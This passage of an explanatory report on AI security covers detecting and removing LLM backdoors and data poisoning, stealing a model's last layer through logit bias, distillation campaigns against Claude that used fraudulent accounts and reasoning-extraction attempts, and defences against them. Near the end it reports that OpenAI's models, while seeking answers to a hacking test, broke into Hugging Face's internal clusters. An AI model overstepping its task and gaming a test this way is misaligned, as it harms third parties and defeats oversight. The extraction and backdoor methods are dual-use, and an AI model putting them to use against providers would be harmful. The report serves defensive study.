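| BAIT | Output probabilities | Average AUC of 0.98 on 153 models | not given |
| Khilar's weight comparison | Weights, base model and clean fine-tuned versions | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 |

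A public puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street shows how much harder the task becomes with a large model and no hints. Contestants received a practice model and three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, describes how one team amplified the weight changes in the practice model until it began to output the golden ratio, then searched for inputs with the same effect. The inputs they found mentioned pi, which was very close to the intended trigger. According to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, that trigger was the first 15 digits of pi.

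For the first large model, the official trigger was a board from the Game of Life, a simulation of cells on a grid, and the backdoor made the model work out the board's next state. The same approach instead produced a string of nonsense that made the model repeat "ODE". The team had good reason to take this string seriously, because the same search found no reliable trigger in the original DeepSeek-V3. Anthropic-style probes didn't help the team either, because harmless unusual strings scored about as high as real triggers. Other contestants found strange behaviour that Jane Street hadn't planted.

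Reese and colleagues call accidental weaknesses of this kind "natural" trojans. For example, an image model may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them. An alarm therefore doesn't prove sabotage, though an attacker could exploit an accidental weakness too.

### Tracing the training examples

If the responder has found the trigger, the easiest way to trace the poison is to search the training data for it. This fails when the trigger never appears in the data, as in the attack that used optimised text to teach a model a secret answer. If the responder knows only the bad answer, they can use data attribution to try to estimate which training examples caused it.

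The direct method is to retrain the model without each example in turn and see whether the behaviour disappears. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this usually takes far too much computing. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a bad answer $q$ and a training example $z$, the estimate is

$$I(z) = -\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z),$$

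where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the model's error and $H$ describes how the training error curves around the current weights. A strongly negative value means that giving $z$ more weight in training would make the bad answer more likely.

Suppose a toy model has two weights, the bad answer's gradient is $(3, -1)$, and $H$ is left out. A training example with the gradient $(2, -1)$ scores $-(3 \times 2 + 1 \times 1) = -7$, which makes it a suspect. An example with the gradient $(1, 3)$ scores zero, because training on it moves the weights at right angles to the bad answer's gradient.

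The calculation is demanding because every training example needs its own gradient. Computing them all takes about as much work as one pass of training, and many models train for only one pass. For a model with a billion weights, each gradient takes up 4 GB, so storing the gradients for 10 million documents would take 40 million GB. $H$ would have a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers have to approximate it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes the resources that existing methods need as prohibitive.

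Influence estimates aren't very reliable either. *Under the Influence* (2026) found that the top-ranked pretraining examples were relevant on average but didn't always have the property the researchers were tracing. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched the effect of actually removing or reweighting the examples. An influence score is a reason to inspect a document, but it is weak evidence against the person who wrote it.

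Records of where the data came from greatly reduce the work of tracing a poison. Suppose the hospital bought 10,000 sample answers from 20 contractors and recorded who wrote each one. If one contractor is suspected, the hospital has to examine only 500 answers. It could also repeat the fine-tuning 20 times, leaving out a different contractor each time, and measure each contractor's actual effect instead of estimating it. This would miss two dishonest contractors if each had supplied enough poison to plant the backdoor alone. The hospital would then have to leave out contractors in groups.

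### Trying to train the backdoor away

Further safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. The adversarial training also made the backdoors harder to detect. Fine-tuning on ordinary clean data nearly eliminated one backdoor in Llama but only weakened the Alan Turing Institute's gibberish backdoor.

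Machine unlearning looks more promising because it targets the poisoned examples directly. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods under generous conditions, giving each the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. Some methods continued training on the clean data. Others reversed the training steps for the poisoned examples, retrained only the last layers, or weakened the weights that mattered most for the poison.

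The researchers tested removal methods on an image classifier and on a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights, which they fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. In one attack on GPT-2, a trigger word such as "Disney" changed how the model classified a review. They poisoned 1.5% of the training data, a far larger share than in the 250-document experiment. No method matched retraining from scratch on both accuracy and removal of the poison.

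Continued training on clean data repaired general damage quite well. It raised the poisoned image classifier's accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% after full retraining. But it typically failed against poison aimed at particular inputs. Reversing the training steps helped against some attacks on the image classifier, but when used against general damage, it left the classifier no more accurate than random guessing.

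Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for why poison can survive attempts to remove it, which they tested on simpler models. Removing poison requires a larger change to the weights than removing the same number of ordinary examples, so a method limited to a small amount of computation may stop too early. The weights also have to move in a direction in which training on clean examples hardly moves them. This would explain why more clean training can leave a backdoor almost intact.

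Later work mostly supports this pessimism about unlearning. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on poisoned image classifiers, again with all the poisoned data already identified, and found that success varied greatly with the attack and the setting. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, 2025) reports that a leading unlearning method had mostly hidden dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples brought most of it back.

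Some methods offer partial answers. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) presents a method for cases where the responder has found only some of the poison. It reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations during training and improved removal when the trigger was unknown. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes using a harmless backdoor to remove unknown ones through shared internal mechanisms, and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) pursues a similar idea.

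That idea is plausible. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoors that switch a model's output language partly reuse the components that normally control it. Two backdoors with similar effects might therefore share components, but there is less reason to expect this of a backdoor that produces gibberish and one that steals files. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still an unsolved problem and that defenders can't be certain a treated model is clean.

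### Deleting a person's data

Developers also use unlearning when someone asks them to delete personal data. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld note in *Hard to Forget* that strict interpretations of the right to erasure extend to models trained on the data. If a patient asks the hospital to delete their letters, removing the files may not be enough.

In one respect this is easier than removing poison, because the hospital knows exactly which letters to remove. But it is hard to check whether approximate unlearning has worked. The usual check is a membership test, and most of the eight methods did well on a standard one. Pawelczyk and colleagues also used a more sensitive check. They had added random noise to some training examples and kept a record of it, so they could look for that noise in the model after unlearning. They still found traces of the supposedly forgotten examples.

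The hospital's best option is probably to keep an untouched copy of the base model and repeat the fine-tuning without the patient's letters. This fully removes the letters' influence if the base model was never trained on them and the hospital doesn't reuse synthetic letters or other data derived from them. The hospital could handle several requests in one run if the legal deadline allows. A developer whose pretraining data includes the person's details would have to repeat far more work.

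### Going back to a clean checkpoint

The cost of a rollback depends mainly on when the poison entered training. Suppose a company trains a model for $T = 100$ days and saves a checkpoint every $c = 10$ days. Its records show that the model first trained on a poisoned source $d = 63.5$ days into the run. The last clean checkpoint is from day 60, so the company must repeat

$$T - c\left\lfloor \frac{d}{c} \right\rfloor = 100 - 10 \times 6 = 40 \text{ days}.$$

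If the run uses 1,000 processors at an assumed price of $2 an hour each, a day costs $48,000.

| What the company knows | Last safe checkpoint | Days to repeat | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison entered at 63.5 days, checkpoints every day | Day 63 | 37 | $1.8 million |
| Poison entered at 63.5 days, checkpoints every 10 days | Day 60 | 40 | $1.9 million |
| Poison entered at some point after day 20 | Day 20 | 80 | $3.8 million |
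| No idea | None | 100 | $4.8 million |

More frequent checkpoints would save only three days here, while a record of when each source entered training could save 60 days. The relevant date is when the model trained on the poison, which may be much later than when the company downloaded it. If the company shuffled all its text before training, the poison is probably spread over the whole run, so there may be no useful clean checkpoint. A company that does go back to a checkpoint would also have to repeat any later fine-tuning.

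If the responder knows the trigger but not when the poison entered, they can test the saved checkpoints for the backdoor. If there are ten, they can start in the middle and halve the range each time, which takes at most four tests to find the first checkpoint in which the backdoor works. The poison may have entered well before that checkpoint. In the 250-document experiment, the backdoor began to form only after the model had trained on 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so an earlier checkpoint could pass the test even though it had already been trained on dozens of them. The responder should therefore go back further, to a point before the suspect source appears in the records.

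Retraining also fails if too much of the poison stays in the data. Schoepf and Foster point out that poisoned examples nobody identified can plant the backdoor again. If the company found and deleted only 100 of 250 poisoned documents, the remaining 150 might well be enough. Dropping the entire suspect source is safer, even if most of its documents are harmless.

### Putting the model back into service

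A clean scan makes a backdoor less likely, but how much less depends on which backdoors the scanner can find. Suppose a responder thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has one. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41, or about 12%. Assuming that it never raises false alarms, the chance of a backdoor after a clean scan is

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.12}{0.20 \times 0.12 + 0.80} \approx 3\%.$$

If half of the plausible backdoors are of kinds the scanner can't detect, the overall miss rate is 56% and the answer is about 12%. The true share is unknown, so a responder shouldn't rely much on the exact figure.

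Some backdoors may be impossible to find by any practical method. According to Khilar's summary, Goldwasser and others proved that an attacker who constructs the weights of certain kinds of network can hide a backdoor from every efficient test, under standard cryptographic assumptions. An attacker who can only poison the data may be more limited. Kaneko argues that if ordinary training can learn to recognise a trigger, an investigator with the weights can reconstruct it. That would help with poisoned web text, but not with a model downloaded from an unknown source, whose weights an attacker may have constructed.

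The strongest evidence that a model has been repaired is a record showing that the company went back to a checkpoint from before the suspect source entered training and retrained without that source. This evidence doesn't depend on anybody finding the trigger. If the trigger is known, the company should also test the retrained model with it, including partial and reworded versions. If 3,000 varied prompts with the trigger produce no bad answers, the company can be about 95% confident that the backdoor works less than 0.1% of the time on similar prompts. It should repeat the test after a little harmless fine-tuning, in case the backdoor is only hidden.

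The company can also test its investigators by planting new backdoors in copies of the repaired model and giving them those copies along with an untouched one, without saying which is which. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a similar exercise at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, where four teams investigated a model without being told about its hidden objective. If a team misses most of the planted backdoors, its failure to find one in the untouched copy is only weak evidence that the copy is clean.

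How much evidence is enough depends on what the model can do. The hospital might reasonably let a retrained model draft summaries that a doctor checks against the original letters. It should want much more evidence before letting the same model run commands on its computers, where one triggered answer could install an attacker's program before anyone reads it.

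## Copying a model through its public interface: the campaigns against Claude

Copying a model through its public interface leaves the original intact, so the owner has nothing to repair and may never notice. It yields less than stealing the weight file, which gives the thief the whole model at once. Researchers have recovered a single layer of some commercial models exactly, and that seems to be about the limit for now.

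But a customer can also train another model on the answers, and Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have done this with its model Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer. The campaigns in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* add up to roughly 190 million. It is much less clear what the laboratories gained from these exchanges.

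### Recovering one layer exactly

In its last step, a language model turns a fairly short list of numbers, the hidden vector, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If $g$ is the hidden vector and $W$ is the matrix of weights in the last layer, the scores are

$$z = Wg.$$

The model then converts the scores into probabilities. LLaMA 7B, an open model, computes its 32,000 scores from a hidden vector of only 4,096 numbers, so the scores are not independent of one another. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) exploited this dependence in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

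Suppose a toy model has four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers. An attacker sends three prompts and gets these scores:

$$z_1 = (1, 2, 3, 0), \quad z_2 = (3, 1, 4, 5), \quad z_3 = (2, -1, 1, 5).$$

The third list is the second minus the first. Every further prompt will also produce some mixture of the first two lists, so the attacker can conclude that the hidden vector has two numbers. Writing those two lists as columns gives

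$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\\3&4\\0&5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix on the right is the model's real last layer, and the second holds the hidden vectors for the two prompts. The attacker has only the matrix on the left and can't tell how it splits into those two, so the attacker has recovered the layer only "up to a linear change". The attacker's matrix is still nearly as good as the real layer, because a model could use it with hidden vectors adjusted to match and give exactly the same scores.

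With a real model, rounding errors prevent any list from being an exact mixture of the others. The attacker therefore uses a standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, to measure how much each independent direction contributes to the scores, and looks for the point where the contributions drop suddenly. Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models and came within one dimension of the true width for five of them. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

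Commercial services didn't show customers all the scores. OpenAI's interface gave the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bonus, called a logit bias, to the scores of chosen tokens. An attacker could use the bonus to push four unlikely tokens into the top five alongside a fixed reference token, then subtract the bonus to get their original scores relative to the reference. Repeating this across the vocabulary gives all the scores, four at a time.

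With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two older models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12. They also found the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed both widths but asked the researchers not to publish them. They estimated that recovering the full last layer of these two versions would have cost $2,000 and $8,000.

That is cheap, but the attacker gets only a small part of the model. The last layer of LLaMA 7B has about 131 million weights, less than 2% of the model, and the last layer of the 65-billion-weight version is only about 0.4% of it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that learning this layer's weights has no immediate practical consequences, though the width is a clue to a model's total size.

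They also saw no obvious way to reach the layers below. Khilar (2026) explains part of the reason in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*. Many different sets of weights in a deeper layer can produce exactly the same outputs, so no number of queries can distinguish between them. In Khilar's toy network, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one deeper matrix could change without affecting any output. The toy inputs used only 8 of the network's 64 dimensions, so the share of such weights in a real model could be much smaller.

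After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One option in the paper is to forbid customers from using the bonus and seeing log-probabilities in the same request, because the combination makes the attack about ten times cheaper. Removing the bonus would be safer, but honest programmers use it to keep a model's output in a fixed format. Replacing it with a list of banned tokens would preserve some of those uses.

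Adding noise to the scores is a weaker defense, at least for hiding the width. In Khilar's toy model, the attack still found the correct width when the noise was about as large as the scores, although the error in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise.

### Turning answers into training data

Distillation needs only ordinary text, so it still works when a provider hides the scores. The copier sends prompts to a strong model, the teacher, saves the answers and trains a student model to produce them. For a prompt $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

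$$L = -\sum_t \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. A token to which the student gives a 10% chance adds 2.3 to this total. Once training raises the chance to 50%, it adds only 0.7. This is the same calculation as in pretraining, but the text comes from a better model and covers exactly the tasks the copier cares about.

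The teacher's reasoning steps can be more useful than its answers. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, which helps the student little with the next problem. A worked solution of 500 tokens shows the method, and the student learns from every token. Leading models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and providers often hide it or show only a summary.

A copier can also use the teacher to grade the student's attempts, write practice tasks and clean up training data. The student then learns from the grades by reinforcement learning. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman describe copiers asking for pairs of answers ranked from better to worse, which developers otherwise have to pay people to produce.

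The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights, its original training data or the software that trained it. It may not learn the teacher's safeguards either, because the copier can leave refusals out of the training set. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. This is plausible, since better general reasoning helps in those subjects too, but Anthropic gives no figures.

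Training a model well on another model's answers is also harder than collecting the answers. Wildeford and Bearman, who want strong action against copiers, acknowledge that the new data can interact unpredictably with the student model's existing training and doesn't always improve the model. They call the size of the transfer "unclear and disputed".

### The February disclosure

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax got around this by buying access from resellers that ran large networks of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic closed one account, another took its place. One reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

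The three campaigns used about 24,000 accounts in total. MiniMax's was the largest, with over 13 million exchanges, mostly about coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot's had over 3.4 million, which also covered data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek's had only about 150,000, or about 1% of the exchanges.

DeepSeek made unusual requests. It sometimes gave Claude a finished answer and asked for the reasoning that might have led to it, which produces worked solutions for training. At other times it had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, or rewrite politically sensitive questions in a form that Chinese censors would accept.

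Each of the 24,000 accounts sent about 670 prompts on average, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. A single prompt would not have attracted attention either. Anthropic gives the example of a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. The campaigns became apparent because hundreds of coordinated accounts, all seeking the same narrow ability, together sent versions of such a prompt tens of thousands of times.

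Anthropic used different evidence to work out who was behind the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to individual researchers. Metadata from Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own services.

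Together these are good grounds for the accusations. But the announcement doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic's reading of them.

Anthropic responded with classifiers, programs trained to recognise copying in the traffic, and with tools for spotting coordinated accounts. It tightened checks on the education, security-research and startup accounts that resellers most often exploited, and shared technical details with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It was also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training a rival model.

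OpenAI and Google made similar accusations the same month. Defense One (2026) quotes a letter in which OpenAI told members of a House committee on China that it had evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distill models from OpenAI and other American laboratories. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* describes Google's statement as an accusation that Chinese companies were harvesting its technology in coordinated campaigns.

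### NSTM-4 and the campaigns since

The White House took up the accusations on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of government departments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. Without naming any companies, Kratsios wrote that foreign groups, mainly in China, were using coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) to extract abilities from American models at industrial scale.

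According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios's memorandum describes the copies as cheaper models that lack the originals' full abilities. ASIS International adds that the copies can appear to perform about as well as the originals on selected benchmarks. Kratsios also warned that copiers could deliberately remove security protections.

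The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require the government to assess such attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In June, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on military AI. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that the memorandum also calls for protecting American models from Chinese distillation.

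The copying apparently grew anyway. Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, then raised its figure for May to July to over 151 million. Its September report covers seven laboratories:

| Laboratory | Exchanges in the February disclosure | Exchanges in the September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | — | 151 million | May to July |
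| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | — | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | — | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | not given | — |
| SenseTime | — | not given | — |

The counts are minimums, and the periods are too different for a fair ranking. Part of the growth may also reflect better detection.

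The methods had changed too. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, fewer than six per account per day. Those requests came from real people doing ordinary work, so they would have been much less repetitive than the requests whose repetition exposed the earlier campaigns.

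This also harmed the laboratories' customers. A prompt sent to Moonshot's model Kimi could have passed through a reseller to an American company without the user's knowledge. Anthropic found internal company documents, working passwords, and Chinese police and surveillance data among the relayed requests. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi saved users' sessions with its own models and later replayed them to Claude. A hospital that sent its letters to one of these services could have unknowingly exposed them to several other companies.

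Other laboratories could get Claude's outputs without querying it themselves. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, whose suppliers had logged people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic says MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not MiniMax's.

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory that does name companies. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They go much further than NSTM-4 by calling distillation the core of these companies' AI development.

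The advisory's lists of copied models contain slips that don't undermine its main accusation but are a reason not to treat every entry as established. It names GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But those two models came out in August and September 2025, and DeepSeek released R1 early that year, so their answers could only have helped train later updates. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

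Townsend (2026) writes in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that in October the security company Xint reported a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move reasoning traces between models and could have made distillation cheaper.

### How much did the copiers gain?

Exchange counts measure how much data the laboratories collected, not how much their models improved. If an average exchange contains 1,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges from the February disclosure contain 150 million tokens, and Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contain 151 billion. Alibaba's total would be about 1% of the 13 trillion tokens in VaultGemma's training data, but it would still be very large for fine-tuning, where a few thousand good examples can change a model's behaviour.

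Not every exchange became a training example. Anthropic attributed 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Z.ai, which used most of them to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software. That is closer to ordinary heavy use of a coding assistant, although Anthropic doesn't allow Chinese companies to use Claude this way.

Some experts doubt that distillation explains much of China's progress. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Z.ai's model of that name depended mainly on reinforcement learning, and that a company can't simply distill the practice environments, the infrastructure to run them or the methods for combining them. This is right about the infrastructure but less so about the environments, because Anthropic says Z.ai used Claude to write tasks, provide solutions and judge answers, all of which are useful in reinforcement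 learning.

The Information reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped a coding leaderboard from Arena, a company that ranks models, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said this challenged the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. The US agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Both claims could be true, since a model can learn from another model's answers and then surpass it on some tasks through further training, though it would be surprising if imitation alone produced that result.

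The best evidence that copying matters may be how companies responded when it became harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and that one anonymous source blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, describes Moonshot switching to Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Moonshot would hardly have switched if the data were worthless. But the claim about Z.ai rests on that single source, and new American limits on Chinese companies' access to chips took effect the same month. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that November.

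Distillation probably gave these companies a useful shortcut, especially in reasoning and coding, but the published evidence doesn't show that it was the core of their work. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. Wildeford and Bearman also say that Chinese companies make advances of their own.

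### Standard practice, broken contracts and fraud

Anthropic says AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Google and OpenAI sell tools that let customers do it. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that distillation is not illegal and is common outside China too. A customer who pays the full price, gives a real name and trains a rival model on the answers may have breached a contract without breaking any law.

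Anthropic alleges that the campaigns used accounts that resellers opened with false identities, stolen cards and stolen keys. That would be fraud whatever the buyer did with the answers, and it would harm others besides Anthropic, such as the companies whose keys the resellers used. It is harder to call the copying itself theft. Wildeford and Bearman want sanctions under a US law on stolen trade secrets, but acknowledge that applying it to a model's answers would be a novel interpretation.

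Critics also find it odd that companies make this complaint after training their own models on other people's writing, often without asking. One reader of Wildeford and Bearman's article compared it to robbers complaining about being robbed. The comparison weakens any moral claim that nobody may learn from a model's output without permission, though it doesn't excuse stolen credit cards.

The accusers also have something to gain. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and it argued in its February announcement that distillation strengthens the case for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. Fudan University, in Shanghai, published an analysis that describes the accusations as extending an older American story about stolen intellectual property and preparing the way for export controls and sanctions on models and algorithms. That may well be part of the politics, but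 it doesn't make the accusations false.

Some evidence comes from China itself. For its November investigation, Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones. In another review, which MyJoyOnline carried, Reuters found papers and patents in which Chinese military researchers described doing the same. These documents show that the practice is widespread and that many researchers don't hide it, but they can't confirm Anthropic's exchange counts or its claims about fake accounts.

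The accused companies' side is mostly missing. Anthropic's two accounts include no replies from them, and Z.ai did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about GLM-5.5.

So far the accusations have produced few direct penalties. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) noted in October that the US government had not put the companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, over distillation. In a report on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depended on abilities extracted from American models, and recommended penalizing those responsible.

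### What the defenses achieve

AI companies list their defenses but publish few measurements of how well those defenses work. Anthropic doesn't say what share of copying its classifiers catch, or how many honest customers they block. The best available evidence is how the copiers responded to these defenses.

Closing accounts mostly moved the traffic elsewhere. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly switched to a second group. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to an organisation and act against all of that organisation's accounts together. It also asks for proof of identity when it suspects that someone is reselling Claude or using it from a country where it isn't available.

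Identity checks should make it more expensive to open thousands of accounts, but they don't help against a shell company with genuine papers or a laboratory that buys other people's transcripts. They also burden honest customers, who have to hand over documents and may lose access by mistake. Wildeford and Bearman suggest a light check that concentrates on heavy users. That would limit the burden but miss accounts like Moonshot's, which sent only a few requests a day.

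Honest accounts vastly outnumber copiers' accounts, so even an accurate traffic classifier can flag more honest customers than copiers. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and 24,000 of them belong to copiers. A classifier that catches 90% of the copiers' accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would flag 21,600 copiers' accounts and about 49,900 honest ones, so about 70% of the flagged accounts would be innocent. These might include a hospital that sends thousands of letters with the same long instruction. Requiring a second sign of copying, such as a payment card shared with other suspicious accounts, would spare most of these customers.

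For this reason, it is risky to follow the advice of NSA, CISA and FBI to subtly alter answers to suspected copiers so that the answers are less valuable for training. Honest customers whom the classifier flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it, which for the hospital could mean a wrong dose in a summary. Copiers may be more likely to notice, since according to the advisory they already test the quality of answers to detect countermeasures. If the provider blocked the request instead, an innocent customer could at least notice and complain.

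Hiding the model's reasoning is probably the most useful defense, because it removes the most valuable training material while still giving customers their answers. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, and with Fable 5.1 it stopped new API accounts from changing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to extract the encrypted reasoning. As a result, customers can't check how the model reached its answer, and honest developers with these accounts can't edit a long conversation to shorten it or correct a mistake.

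Copiers still look for gaps in Claude's defenses. One laboratory sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. The defenses stopped the vast majority, but the laboratory used the few techniques that worked in a larger campaign. If a defense stops all but one technique in a thousand, someone who tries 12,000 can expect about a dozen to work.

Strong safeguards on one model can also push copiers to another. Anthropic says the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model led Z.ai to give up trying to copy its hacking skills and switch to Claude Opus 4.6 and a competitor's model, which Z.ai thought had weaker safeguards. Moonshot's reported move to Google and Meta fits this pattern. The defenses would work better if companies adopted them together, and sharing information about suspicious accounts would help.

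Anthropic could describe the documents and passwords in the relayed requests only because it had access to the text of those requests. Detecting copying therefore conflicts with zero data retention, as does other monitoring for misuse.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

Watermarks and fingerprints are meant to prove copying after it has happened. To watermark text, a provider can use a secret key to mark half the vocabulary as "green" at each step, with a different half each time, and make the model slightly prefer green tokens. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. If $G$ of $n$ tokens are green, the excess over chance in standard deviations is

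$$z = \frac{G - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}.$$

A student trained on enough watermarked text may pick up a trace of the same preference. Suppose 51% of its tokens are green. Then $z$ is only about 0.6 over 1,000 tokens, which could easily be chance, but about 6.3 over 100,000 tokens, which is almost certainly not chance if the tokens are roughly independent. The owner could collect that much text by querying the student's public interface.

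The watermark slightly lowers the quality of answers for honest users, because the model sometimes picks a less suitable word. It is weakest in code and mathematics, where often only one token is right, and these are among the subjects the copiers wanted most. A copier can also have another model rewrite the answers before training on them. And since people post a lot of AI-generated text online, a company's model might pick up a faint watermark from ordinary web pages even if the company never queried the teacher. Anthropic doesn't mention watermarks among its defenses or its grounds for naming the laboratories.

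A fingerprint is a more specific mark. The provider gives suspected copiers an unusual but harmless answer to certain questions, then later asks the suspect's model the same questions. If an unrelated model has a 10% chance of matching each of 20 unusual answers, its chance of matching at least ten is about 7 in a million. Fingerprinting works only if the copier asks those questions, or others that would teach its model the same answers, and trains on the replies. Bouaziz and colleagues designed a method for dataset owners to teach a model a secret answer that never appears in its training data. This method could get around the first condition.

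Fingerprints can affect honest users less than degraded answers do, because the provider can choose questions where an odd reply does no harm, such as a request for an invented name. But a copier who filters out unusual answers may remove them. According to the US agencies, the laboratories also collected answers from several companies' models, which makes each company's fingerprint a smaller part of the training data and harder to detect in the model trained on it.

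## Break-ins at AI platforms: Hugging Face and Fireworks in 2026

An intruder who breaks in to steal a model's weights may also find keys, datasets and customers' records, unlike someone who copies the model only by querying it. In 2026 intruders broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and datasets, and Fireworks AI, which runs open models for more than 10,000 customers. Neither company has reported losing a complete model, but credentials and data held by Fireworks led to further break-ins at its customers.

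### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face automatically processes the datasets that people upload. In July, an intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in the software that loads datasets. One flaw exposed files, including keys, on the processing machine, and the other let the intruder run code there. The intruder then collected more credentials and used them to reach several internal clusters, which are groups of machines that run the company's services. OpenAI (2026) later identified the intruder as a combination of its own models, which were looking for the answers to a hacking test it had set them.

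Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company detected the break-in with a language model that reads security logs and separates real signals from daily noise. The system flagged the break-in from a combination of signals rather than any single alert.

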